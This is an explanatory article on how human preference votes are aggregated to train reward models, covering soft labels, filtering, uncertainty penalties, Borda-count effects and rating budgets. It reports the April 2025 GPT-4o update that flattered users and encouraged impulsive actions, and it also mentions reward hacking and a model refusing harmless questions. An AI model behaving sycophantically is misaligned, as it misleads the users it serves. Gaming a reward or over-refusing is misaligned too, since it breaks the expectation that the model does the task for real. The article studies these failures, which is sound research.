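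One dataset can involve several of these roles. Coyne recommends separating the judgment into parts and treating each differently. For example, a developer could use majority labels for factual accuracy and soft labels for tone.

### Soft labels from a few votes

Soft labels record the share of votes for each response but not the number of votes. A pair with 3 of 3 votes for A and a pair with 30 of 30 both get a label of 1. The beta-binomial formula with a Beta(2,2) prior, which adds two votes for each response, gives 5/7, or 0.71, for the first pair and 32/34, or 0.94, for the second. The corresponding score gaps are 0.92 and 2.8 instead of infinity. The prior is centered on 0.5 because the order of the responses in the data is usually arbitrary.

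*Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach* (2023) similarly treats the recorded votes as a sample from a wider distribution of preferences, and trains a preference model to estimate that distribution.

However, smoothing makes preferences look weaker where votes are scarce, and a reward model already combines evidence from similar pairs. Suppose 60% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, and the data contain thousands of such pairs with one vote each. The raw labels average 0.60, which is correct. With a Beta(2,2) prior, each vote becomes a label of 0.6 or 0.4, and the labels average only 0.52. With 30 votes per pair, they would average 0.59. The prior still helps if the reward model would otherwise memorize individual labels. Using the raw vote share as the label and giving pairs with few votes less weight avoids this bias.

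Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain why raw soft labels work in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. Any label whose average equals the true share of people preferring A gives the same expected loss, whether it comes from one vote or many. Finer labels are less noisy, and the researchers prove that using them instead of single votes never increases a standard measure of how easily a model can fit noise.

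In a test with simulated labels, a reward model with 27 billion parameters supplied the "true" share of votes for each pair of responses, and the researchers trained two smaller models either on those shares or on single votes drawn from them. Training on the shares instead of single votes raised accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, from 76.7% to 81.9% for one model and from 82.4% to 87.0% for the other. On new pairs from the training dataset, the gains were only 0.5 and 0.3 points. The experiment used no human votes, and shares calculated from three or four real raters are much noisier than the exact shares used here.

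### Filtering out disagreement

Many developers remove disagreement before training. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta's Llama team asked annotators to mark preferences as marginal, slight, clear or significant. The team then trained Llama 3 only on the two strongest levels and treated them alike.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used a more elaborate filter. They asked three to five annotators to compare each pair of responses in HelpSteer2 directly, on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. For each pair, they kept the three most similar votes, averaged them and rounded to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs where those three votes were more than two points apart. They also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, such as one with votes of −1, −1 and 1.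 This left 7,118 pairs.

Keeping only the three most similar votes can reverse a result. If three annotators slightly prefer the first response (−1) and two strongly prefer the second (3), the average of all five votes is 0.6, which rounds to a slight preference for the second. The filter keeps only the three −1 votes, which gives a slight preference for the first.

The filter also treats pairs differently depending on how many votes they have. Suppose half of raters would choose −2 and half would choose 2. With three votes, a pair passes only if all three agree, which happens 25% of the time. With four votes, it passes 62.5% of the time. With five, at least three votes always match, so the pair always passes and gets a clear winner, even though raters are evenly split.

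After filtering, agreement between annotators, measured by a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Removing votes that disagree would raise agreement whether those votes were mistakes or reflected minority tastes, so the increase doesn't show that the labels are more accurate.

Wang and colleagues also tested a loss that multiplies each pair's majority-style loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. Like the sum over votes, this works like repeating the pair, but the weight depends on the preference's strength instead of the number of raters. With a 70-billion-parameter model, this loss raised RewardBench accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7%.

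An older experiment tested the effect of training reward models on only easy or only disputed pairs. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the TL;DR dataset, which records people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Some pairs had many votes, including one that split 11 to 11 and another that went 22 to 0. From the pairs with more than one vote, the researchers built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one that matched the spread of agreement in the full data, and one chosen at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other pairs.

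The reward model was most accurate when trained on the set with the full spread of agreement, and least accurate when trained on the lowest-agreement set. The researchers also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. For relevance, the rank correlation was 0.74 with the full spread, 0.51 with the highest-agreement set and 0.09 with the lowest-agreement set. But for factual consistency, the highest-agreement set gave the highest correlation, 0.75, compared with 0.35 for the full spread.

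Gooding and Mansoor suggest that unanimous pairs often differ in obvious ways, so a reward model trained only on them may learn superficial features. The results support keeping some disputed pairs, but the experiment covered only summarization. It also tested which pairs to train on, not how to combine their votes. Because few pairs had repeated votes, the random set had a similar spread of agreement to the best-performing set. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer careful balancing to random selection.

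Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with simulated ties. They kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and replaced a quarter of the clear preferences with ties. Accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset rose by just over one percentage point for both models. When all the pairs were ties, accuracy fell below 50%, because a model can fit ties perfectly by giving every response the same score.

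### Tests of soft and majority labels

Zhang and colleagues compared training on majority labels with training on the sum over votes, using human preferences, an 8-billion-parameter model and 500 test pairs from each dataset. Models trained on majority labels predicted individual annotators' choices slightly better, with 66.3% accuracy against 64.8% on MultiPref and 68.3% against 67.8% on HelpSteer2. With only 500 pairs, differences this small could be noise.

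Using every vote made the reward model less confident. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, it gave the preferred response an average 67% chance, compared with 79% for the model trained on majority labels. But neither model could tell disputed pairs from agreed ones. The researchers measured how often a model's two scores were closer together for a strongly disputed pair than for an agreed one. Guessing would achieve 50%, and all the Bradley-Terry models scored between 44% and 49%. One possible reason is that a model can give similar scores to the responses in a new disputed pair only if it can recognize from the text that people will disagree.

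*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares majority labels with the average per pair. The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref or on HelpSteer3, a newer dataset in the same series as HelpSteer2. PPE-P is a benchmark of human preferences. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

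| Training data and labels | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier score | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, soft | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, majority | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, soft | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, majority | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Soft labels did better in three of the four comparisons, on both accuracy and Brier score, but the largest difference in accuracy favored majority labels. Soft labels also produced smaller score gaps, as the arithmetic predicts. When the researchers used the reward models to train a language model, the one trained on majority labels became unreliable sooner.

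The evidence from classification favors soft labels more clearly. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on three datasets covering images and language, including judgments of politeness. Classifiers trained on soft labels were at least as accurate as those trained on majority labels on every dataset, and the KL divergence between their predictions and the annotators' split was 32% lower on average. These gains may not carry over to reward models, because a reward model must express every preference as a difference between two scores, while a classifier predicts categories for one item at a time.

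In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) varied the number of annotators. They too studied only classification, using 10,000 small photographs that many people had labeled. They compared soft labels with a method called multipass, which uses one person's vote for each image and switches to another vote on each new pass through the data. Multipass trains on hard labels, but not majority labels, and over many passes they give the same average target as soft labels. The table shows the prediction error, measured as the average loss against the full set of human labels.

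| Votes per image | Soft labels | One vote per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.524 |

Using one vote at a time was better at every vote count, though each result averages only five training runs. With all the votes, a similar method that draws a random vote for each pass did about as well as soft labels (0.505 against 0.510), while majority labels did much worse (0.728).

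The researchers suggest that changing the labels keeps the classifier from overfitting to the error in a small sample of votes. If the same holds for reward models, a developer could train on one vote per pair in each pass. But the classifiers were trained for 200 passes, and a reward model trained for a single pass would use only one vote per pair.

### Predicting how much people disagree

A single score per response can't distinguish a pair where every rater is indifferent from one where half the raters strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other. In both cases, the predicted share is 50% and the score gap is zero.

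One remedy is for the reward model to predict an average score r and a spread s for each response, where s represents how much people's opinions of it vary. If opinions follow a normal distribution and are independent, the chance that a rater prefers A is

Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Zhang and colleagues trained a version that also allows for correlation between a rater's opinions of the two responses. It divides the possible differences into ties, slight preferences and significant preferences, and training matches their predicted frequencies to the annotators' votes. Accuracy was about the same as with an ordinary reward model, but the share of correct rankings of disputed against agreed pairs rose to 61.5% on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2. Another version, which predicts how many annotators would give a response each rating from 1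 to 5, reached 64.8% on HelpSteer2. These are modest improvements on guessing.

Fang and colleagues point out that comparisons alone can't determine the scale of r or of the spread s, because doubling every r and every s leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. They solve this by adding two labels to each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If a response has a 69% chance of exceeding 0 and a 31% chance of exceeding 1, its average is 0.5 and its spread is 1. If the chances are 98% and 2%, the average is still 0.5 but the spread is only 0.24.

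With these extra labels, the model trained on MultiPref scored up to 82.1% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for ordinary soft labels. But the extra labels came from another reward model or from AI judges, so part of the gain may come from those systems' quality judgments rather than from better use of human disagreement. On PPE-P, one version scored 58.2%, compared with 59.3% for ordinary soft labels.

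*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses several weighted reward models instead of one. For any two responses A and B, the total weight of the models preferring A should match the share of people who prefer A. If 60% of people prefer A, a model with weight 0.6 could prefer A and another with weight 0.4 could prefer B. The method doesn't require knowing who cast each vote. The researchers train the first reward model on soft labels and the next on the remaining error, readjusting the weights after each addition.

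The researchers tested ensembles of up to eight reward models on four datasets, which averaged between 3.5 and 10 judgments per pair. Three datasets used human votes and one used scores from other reward models. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four models often matched the split of votes better than any single reward model that always picks a winner, and the gains leveled off at about six. The researchers calculated the single model's best possible error from the test votes themselves, which makes the comparison demanding in one respect. But it doesn't show that ensembles beat an ordinary Bradley-Terry model's probabilities, because a Bradley-Terry model can predict values such as 60%, while the single model in this comparison could predict only 0% or 100%.

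The number of votes also limits how well any method can score. Noise in the votes makes even a perfect prediction of the true share differ from the observed share. For a 60–40 preference, a perfect prediction has an average squared error of 0.06 with four votes and 0.024 with ten. A reward model can therefore seem better on one dataset than on another just because the first has more votes per pair.

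### Users who each gave only a few labels

A personalized reward model predicts what a particular user would prefer, but most users provide too few labels to train their own model. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by also using labels from users with similar tastes, as a shopping site does when it recommends products. This is a form of partial pooling that moves each user's estimates toward those of similar users instead of toward the overall average.

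CoPL builds a network that connects each user to the responses that user preferred or rejected. It represents every user and response by a list of numbers, then repeatedly updates each list using the lists of its neighbors in the network. Two users who never judged the same pair can therefore influence each other's lists through a third user. A language model then uses these lists to score responses. It has one component shared by all users and eight specialized ones, and each user's list determines which specialized one it applies.

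Indirect links between users matter because two users rarely label the same pair. In the tests, 10,000 simulated users labeled pairs drawn at random from a set of 25,993. Two users with eight labels each have only about a 0.25% chance of sharing a pair. But each user shares a pair with about 25 others, who in turn share pairs with many more.

The simulated users belonged to two or four groups, each of which cared about a different quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. With two groups, users gave either exactly 8 labels each or a random number from 1 to 15, averaging 8. With four groups, they gave either exactly 16 labels each or a random number from 1 to 31. The table shows the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter model on new pairs. The results for new users come from 100 users outside the training data, who each supplied 8 or 16 labels.

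| Groups and labels per user | One model for everyone | CoPL | CoPL, new users | Separate model for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 groups, exactly 8 | 61.8% | 63.8% | 63.9% | 64.5% |
| 2 groups, 8 on average | 61.8% | 63.5% | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| 4 groups, exactly 16 | 56.2% | 62.6% | 61.6% | 61.5% |
| 4 groups, 16 on average | 56.2% | 62.1% | 62.0% | 61.5% |

The last column comes from models that knew each user's group and had labels for every pair. CoPL was nearly as accurate as these models with two groups and slightly more accurate with four. Uneven label counts reduced its accuracy for existing users by only about half a point. These averages combine users who gave one label with users who gave 15 or 31, so they could hide much lower accuracy for the users with the fewest labels. The training loss also sums over all labels, which gives active users more influence over the shared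 parts of the model.

The single model's main weakness, which its overall accuracy doesn't show, was on pairs where the groups disagreed. With two groups and exactly eight labels, it was right on only 49.9% of those pairs, compared with 74.5% of pairs where the groups agreed. CoPL's gains depended mainly on the network. When the researchers learned each user's list of numbers without it, accuracy with four groups fell from 62.6% to 56.8%, almost the same as using one model for everyone.

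For a new user, CoPL finds existing users who preferred some of the same responses. It then averages their lists, giving more weight to users whose predicted preferences match the new user's labels. This requires no further training, and eight labels gave most of the benefit.

All of these users were artificial, and everyone in a group had the same priorities. Real users may want honesty in medical answers and brevity in recipes, and they sometimes contradict themselves. Eight labels would then provide less information about each person, and a user's nearest neighbors in the network might be less similar than they appear.

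## Which behaviors the aggregation rule rewards

Training a language model against a reward model can turn a slight preference in the votes, or a reward error on a kind of response that few people rated, into something the language model does most of the time. Collecting votes more evenly would prevent some of these problems, but others would remain even if every response received the same number of votes and every rater cast the same number.

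### Overrated responses with few ratings

Training usually balances reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ. At the best trade-off, each response has a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × exp(r/β)

where r is its reward.

Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers are of an unusual kind that is 1 unit worse than the rest. Because few people rated such answers, the reward model overrates them by 2 units, so they look 1 unit better. With a β of 0.2, training raises their share to 60%, and average quality falls by 0.59. If the reward model had underrated them by 2 units, they would have almost vanished, and average quality would have risen by 0.01. Optimization magnifies overestimates, but underestimates of rare answers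 have little effect. A language model can produce thousands of unusual kinds of answer, so some are bound to be badly overrated, as in the winner's curse.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that reward errors among the best responses cause most of the harm. When a reward function misranked only the top responses, win rates looked acceptable while the language model stayed close to its starting point, then collapsed as it moved further away.

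Scores can vary a lot even between reward models trained on the same votes. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with identical data and settings, and the ten gave widely different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. They also simulated a choice among three responses, the worst of which had the noisiest score. A method that ignored the noise did worse than the starting policy 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for a method that accounted for it. The second method was given the noise level of each score, which a developer would have to estimate.

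One remedy is to lower the reward where it is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for how much. They imagine an opponent who can make the rewards worse but pays a cost for departing from the reward model's own estimate of their distribution. If that distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the reward to use in training is

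μ − σ²/(2β)

In the example, suppose the standard deviation is 1 for the unusual answers and 0.2 for the others. The unusual answers' reward falls from 1 to −1.5, and the others' falls from 0 to −0.1, so training no longer favors the unusual answers. But the same penalty would suppress unusual answers that really were 1 unit better.

Developers often estimate σ² by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores vary. Hahami and colleagues show that two simpler rules are extreme cases of their approach. Averaging the scores corresponds to a very large β, and using the lowest score corresponds to a β near zero.

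Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared these rules with their own penalty in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*. Their reward model predicts an average and a spread for each response's score. It treats a response as uncertain if its predicted scores overlap heavily with those of other responses. The penalty subtracts ten times the average overlap from the reward. They used 8-billion-parameter reward models to train a 3-billion-parameter language model, and GPT-4o-mini judged its answers against GPT-4o's. Before training, the language model won 14.6% of these comparisons.

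| Reward used in training | Highest win rate | Training step at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Average of five reward models | 47.0% | 896 |
| Average of five, minus a penalty for disagreement | 47.8% | 896 |
| Lowest score of five | 50.3% | 896 |
| Sun and colleagues' penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

All four alternatives delayed the decline, but only the new penalty raised the peak by much. Removing the penalty gave results close to those of the standard reward model, and with a penalty five times as large, the language model failed to learn a stable strategy. In two examples from Sun and colleagues, the language model trained with the penalty answered harmless questions that the one trained on the standard reward refused.

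The experiment doesn't show that a shortage of ratings caused the decline. The overlap measure rose on unfamiliar material, such as legal questions and Japanese text. But a response whose score is far above the rest overlaps little with them, so it gets a small penalty even if few ratings support it.

Disagreement between reward models is also an imperfect guide to their errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes earlier work that found only a weak relationship between disagreement and error, partly because all the reward models had started from the same language model. If most raters favor long answers, the reward models trained on their votes will probably all learn that preference and agree with each other. More ratings of rare responses would reduce the noise in those responses' scores but not this shared bias.

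*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes lowering rewards both where reward models disagree and where human annotators do. When annotators disagree because their tastes differ, the lower reward steers the language model away from answers that some of them value highly.

### Weak majorities and strong minorities

Suppose 60% of people gain 2 units from response X compared with response Y, and the other 40% lose 10 units. If each person votes according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group chooses X 88% of the time and the second almost never does. X therefore wins 53% of the votes, and the reward model scores it higher than Y. But X is worse than Y by 2.8 units on average (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8).

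Making the counts more even wouldn't change the result, because each person already has equal weight in this example. The votes don't show how strong each person's preference is, since X would also win 53% if everyone preferred it by just 0.11 units. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that no method can always recover a population's average rewards from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data and only two raters.

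When there are more than two responses, the pooled fit follows the Borda count, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning*. In a Borda count election, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below them. A response's Borda count is its average win rate against the alternatives. This average also determines leaderboard rankings when votes are unlimited and every pair is equally common. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the same for a reward model that can give each response any score. Real reward models only approximate these conditions.

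The Borda count can reverse the order of X and Y when the data include other responses. Suppose everyone finds a third response, Z, 3 units worse than Y. Y beats Z in 95% of votes, but X beats Z in only 60%, because the minority prefers even Z to X. Averaged over both opponents, Y's win rate is 71% and X's is 56%, so Y now gets the higher reward. Nobody's opinion of X or Y has changed, but the comparisons with Z reflect how much the minority dislikes X.

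Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and seriously harms the students who need the money. Weighting users' votes to match the mix of incomes among all applicants would correct an excess of high-income users, but low-income students could still be outvoted.

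Ratings on a scale can preserve strength of preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary least-squares regression on people's utilities recovers the average, which would favor Y in the first example. But raters may use the scale differently.

Pooling can also mix votes cast for different purposes. In one part of Anthropic's HH dataset, raters chose the more helpful response, and in another they chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both parts has no input indicating which instruction applies to a new response. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. When the researchers penalized responses with a wide range, the models were much less likely to give the higher score to answers in which a trick prompt had led a chatbot to comply with a harmful request.

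### How much average satisfaction can fall

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how large the loss from pooled comparisons can be. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for each response. Each person votes by the Bradley-Terry formula, with a score difference of γ times the difference in utility, where γ measures how reliably people choose the response they like better. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any language model could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that the method could achieve only half the average utility that was possible.

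If each person votes once, every method has a distortion of at least

(γ/2) × (1 + e^(−γ)) / (1 − e^(−γ))

when there are many possible responses. If people choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, γ is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

The proof relies on a population in which 18.7% of people get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from all the others. Everyone else gets 0 from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. With γ at 4.6, the vote between any two responses splits evenly, so no method can identify the special one from the votes. Yet its average utility is 0.187, compared with 0.081 for any other response.

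RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Without a limit on how far the language model may move from its starting point, training eventually selects the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that the Borda winner's distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or about 5.5 at this γ. For large γ, it is at least about γ, which is twice the minimum for any method.

The choice of comparisons can matter much more when KL divergence is limited. The table gives an example based on their proof, again with γ at 4.6.

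| Response | Utility for 95% of people | Utility for the other 5% | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

C is the best response by far. A beats C in 5.0% of votes, and B beats C in 5.9% because a small group loves B. A would beat B in about 70% of votes between the two, but if 99% of A's comparisons and 99% of B's are against C, B gets the higher fitted reward. If the starting model almost never produces C and the KL limit keeps C rare, training can shift probability only between A and B. It therefore favors B, and people get about a quarter of the utility that A would have given them.

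Uneven counts cause this, because equal numbers of comparisons for every pair would put A above B. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss in such cases can grow exponentially with γ. If the two responses in a comparison aren't drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. They point out that Arena deliberately samples new and highly ranked models more often, so its rankings could in principle have the same problem.

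These are worst cases, and the researchers don't estimate how much utility real systems lose. Their exponential example requires the compared responses to be very different from those the starting model usually gives. How bad the loss can get when the compared responses match the model's usual ones is still unknown.

Gölz and colleagues also analyze Nash learning, which aims to produce a language model that wins at least half of the votes against any other model allowed by the same KL limit. Its distortion never exceeds the minimum of 2.34 at this γ, however the pairs are sampled, as long as each has some chance of appearing. Better use of the comparisons can therefore avoid the extra loss from uneven sampling, but not the loss from missing information about strength of preference.

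### Near-duplicate responses

Preference datasets often contain many versions of almost the same answer, especially when one language model wrote them. Y leads X in the earlier example because Z is one of its two opponents. If the data contain twelve nearly identical versions of X, alongside Y and Z, Y's average win rate falls to 50.9%, while each version of X averages 51.0%, so X gets the higher reward again. Every pair is still equally common, but the twelve versions make up most of Y's opponents, and Y narrowly loses to each.

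Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a near-duplicate response can substantially change the standard Bradley-Terry fit with a ridge penalty. Their alternative gives less weight to responses that resemble others in the data. It represents each response as a point in a space where similar responses lie close together. A response's weight is the share of that space closer to it than to any other response in the data. The fit then multiplies each pair's contribution by the weights of both responses.

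In their illustration, the space is a square with responses at three of its corners. The responses at (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have a weight of 0.375, and the one at (1, 0) has 0.25. Adding a near-duplicate at (0.9, 1) reduces the weight at (1, 1) to 0.025 and gives the new response 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, slightly more than the original response had alone. The closer the duplicate, the smaller the change, and the researchers prove that the fitted rewards barely change if it is close enough. In the X, Y and Z example, the twelve versions of X would share roughly one response's weight, so Y would rank first again.

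Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris. They used GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and simulate three types of rater, who valued food, art and romance differently. With the standard fit, romance got the highest average reward in the original data, but art did after the researchers added near-duplicate descriptions. With the weighted fit, the average rewards hardly changed. The test used one prompt and no human raters, so it doesn't show how often duplicates change the rewards in real datasets.

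The guarantee assumes that any rater will like two responses about equally if the distance between them is small. The researchers measured distance using embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose might have similar embeddings, although one is safe and the other dangerous. The method would then treat an important correction as a duplicate.

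The guarantee also requires many comparisons for every pair, which is unrealistic when a language model writes new responses for each vote. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses to address this. Analysts must also define the space of possible responses, and the weights count every part of that space equally, even parts users would rarely see. An isolated response can therefore get a large weight even if its score is based on very few votes, which makes the rewards noisier.

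### Formatting and length in the French arena

Zilinskas and colleagues used votes from Compar:IA, a public arena run by the French government, to study which surface features tend to accompany a win. They analyzed 137,293 French-language votes, excluding ties, and added terms to the Bradley-Terry model for differences between the two answers in formatting, length and language, measured on the text visible when the person voted. Each language model still has its own score, so these terms don't simply reflect that some models are better than others.

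The table shows how much the odds of winning change when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. The second column gives the corresponding chance of winning an otherwise even contest. Vocabulary variety is the share of different words in a moving 50-word window.

| Feature | Change in odds | Chance of winning | Change in odds, one user message | Change in odds, several messages |
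|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary variety | +16.8% | 53.9% | +16.2% | +13.7% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% | +15.8% | +3.1% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% | +10.9% | +7.7% |
| Headers | +6.8% | 51.6% | +8.6% | +3.5% |

Features that occur together are hard to separate. The figure for bold text was 27.0% when the researchers tested bold alone, 19.0% when they included other formatting, and 11.0% when they also included length and language. The association with bold was also much weaker in longer conversations, but that difference might reflect who chooses to continue a conversation and why.

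A small advantage in each vote can still change a ranking. After the full adjustment, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose responses are heavily formatted, fell 48 places, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rose 43.

They could also change a language model's behavior. An 11% increase in odds corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.10. If a reward model learned to add that much reward for one standard deviation more bold text, and β were 0.05, training would make the answer with more bold text about eight times as likely relative to an otherwise equal answer.

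Uneven sampling of model pairs doesn't seem to explain these associations. Visitors chose the two models themselves in 19% of the battles. When Zilinskas and colleagues kept only battles between randomly chosen models, the figures were 12.4% for bold and 16.0% for vocabulary variety. The figure for length fell to 5.0%, so that association is less certain. The data don't identify users, so a few heavy voters could still account for some of the pattern.

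The study also can't show whether these associations are a bias. Clear formatting may sway voters regardless of content, or it may be part of what makes an answer good. If the adjustment removed only bias, one might expect the adjusted ranking to agree better with tests that don't depend on votes. But among 38 models that also appear in Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the rank correlation with the index fell from 0.72 for the raw ranking to 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. An experiment that varied the presentation but not the content would give a clearer answer.

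### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said such feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses." It believed the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Changes to memory and newer data may also have contributed. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

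The weight given to each reward signal is also an aggregation choice, and a modest change in weight can reverse which behavior training rewards. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 unit below an honest one, while the thumbs signal scores it 2 units above. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.4 units. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. These numbers are invented because OpenAI didn't publish the real weights.

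OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Such trials rely partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so they can have the same bias as the reward. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later said it would block releases over such problems even when user trials look good.

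OpenAI didn't report how the thumbs ratings were distributed across users or kinds of conversation. A small group of frequent raters might have had too much influence, and giving each person equal weight would have corrected that. But if most users tend to reward agreement, equal weights would still have favored flattery, and more ratings of the same kind would have made the reward model more confident in that preference.

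## Spending a fixed rating budget

A developer who can pay for 1,000 ratings could collect one rating on each of 1,000 responses or five on each of 200. To estimate how much people like a language model's responses on average, single ratings are better. With N items and K raters per item, the variance of the average is

(between-item variance)/N + (within-item variance)/(NK)

Between-item variance measures how much true approval differs across responses, and within-item variance measures how much raters of the same response differ. The budget fixes NK, the total number of ratings, so the within-item part is the same however the developer divides them. The between-item part is smallest when N, the number of responses rated, is as large as possible.

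Suppose 60% of all ratings are likes, the between-item variance is 0.04 and the within-item variance is 0.20. The table shows what 1,000 ratings provide, with standard errors in percentage points.

| Raters per item | Items | Variance of the average | Standard error of the average | Typical standard error for one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.00024 | 1.5 | 45 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.00028 | 1.7 | 32 |
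| 5 | 200 | 0.00040 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.00100 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00420 | 6.5 | 4 |

With five raters per item, the developer would need about 1,670 ratings to estimate the average as precisely as 1,000 single ratings do.

This comparison assumes that extra items are free. If producing an item costs c times as much as rating it, the best number of raters per item is about

√(c × within-item variance / between-item variance)

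When c is 4, that is √20, or about 4.5. Items can be this expensive when experts write the questions or an AI agent works for hours on each task.

### When repeated ratings are necessary

The last column of the table shows the main reason for rating a response more than once. Suppose the developer wants 20 good responses to use as training examples, and true approval rates follow a Beta(3,2) distribution, which has the mean and variance assumed above. With one rating per response, the developer can only pick from the liked responses, whose true approval averages 67%. With five ratings on each of 200 responses, about 33 will have five likes, and their true approval averages 80%.

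Repe ​ats are also the only direct way to measure disagreement, but a small number can be enough. If the developer rates 800 responses once and 100 twice, the variance of the overall average rises only from 0.00024 to about 0.00025. In this example, the two raters will disagree on about 40% of the 100 repeated responses, with a standard error of about 5 points. That is precise enough to estimate the within-item variance and choose the amount of shrinkage, but not to identify which responses are controversial.

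### Why studies disagree about repeats

Dorner and Hardt's "Don't label twice" argument concerns choosing between two systems. As Li, Yu and Li (2026) summarize it in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, labeling more items can be better than relabeling the same ones if the budget is large enough and certain assumptions about binary comparisons hold. Suppose two spam filters disagree about many emails, the better filter is right about 60% of those emails, and each human label is correct 80% of the time. If people label 900 of the disputed emails once each, the labels will favor the better filter 56% of the time on average, which is 3.6 standard errors from a tie. If they label 300 emails three times each, the majority label is correct 90% of the time and favors the better filter on 58% of emails on average, but with fewer emails, that is only 2.8 standard errors from a tie.

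In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) also found an advantage to spreading ratings out. Using three datasets in which three annotators labeled the emotion in each turn of a conversation, they revealed some of the votes on one turn and predicted how the annotators would label the next. They compared revealing votes evenly across turns with revealing all three votes on some turns and none on the rest, at five budgets from 0.5 to 2.5 votes per turn. Spreading the votes evenly gave better predictions in all 15 combinations of dataset and budget, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

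The test requires a prediction after every turn, so a plan that leaves many turns without votes is at a disadvantage. However, Wen and colleagues also measured how much each vote helps predict another annotator's label for the same turn. The second vote reduced the prediction error only 32% to 38% as much as the first did. This supports rating every item once before rating any item twice, at least when the goal is to know something about every item.

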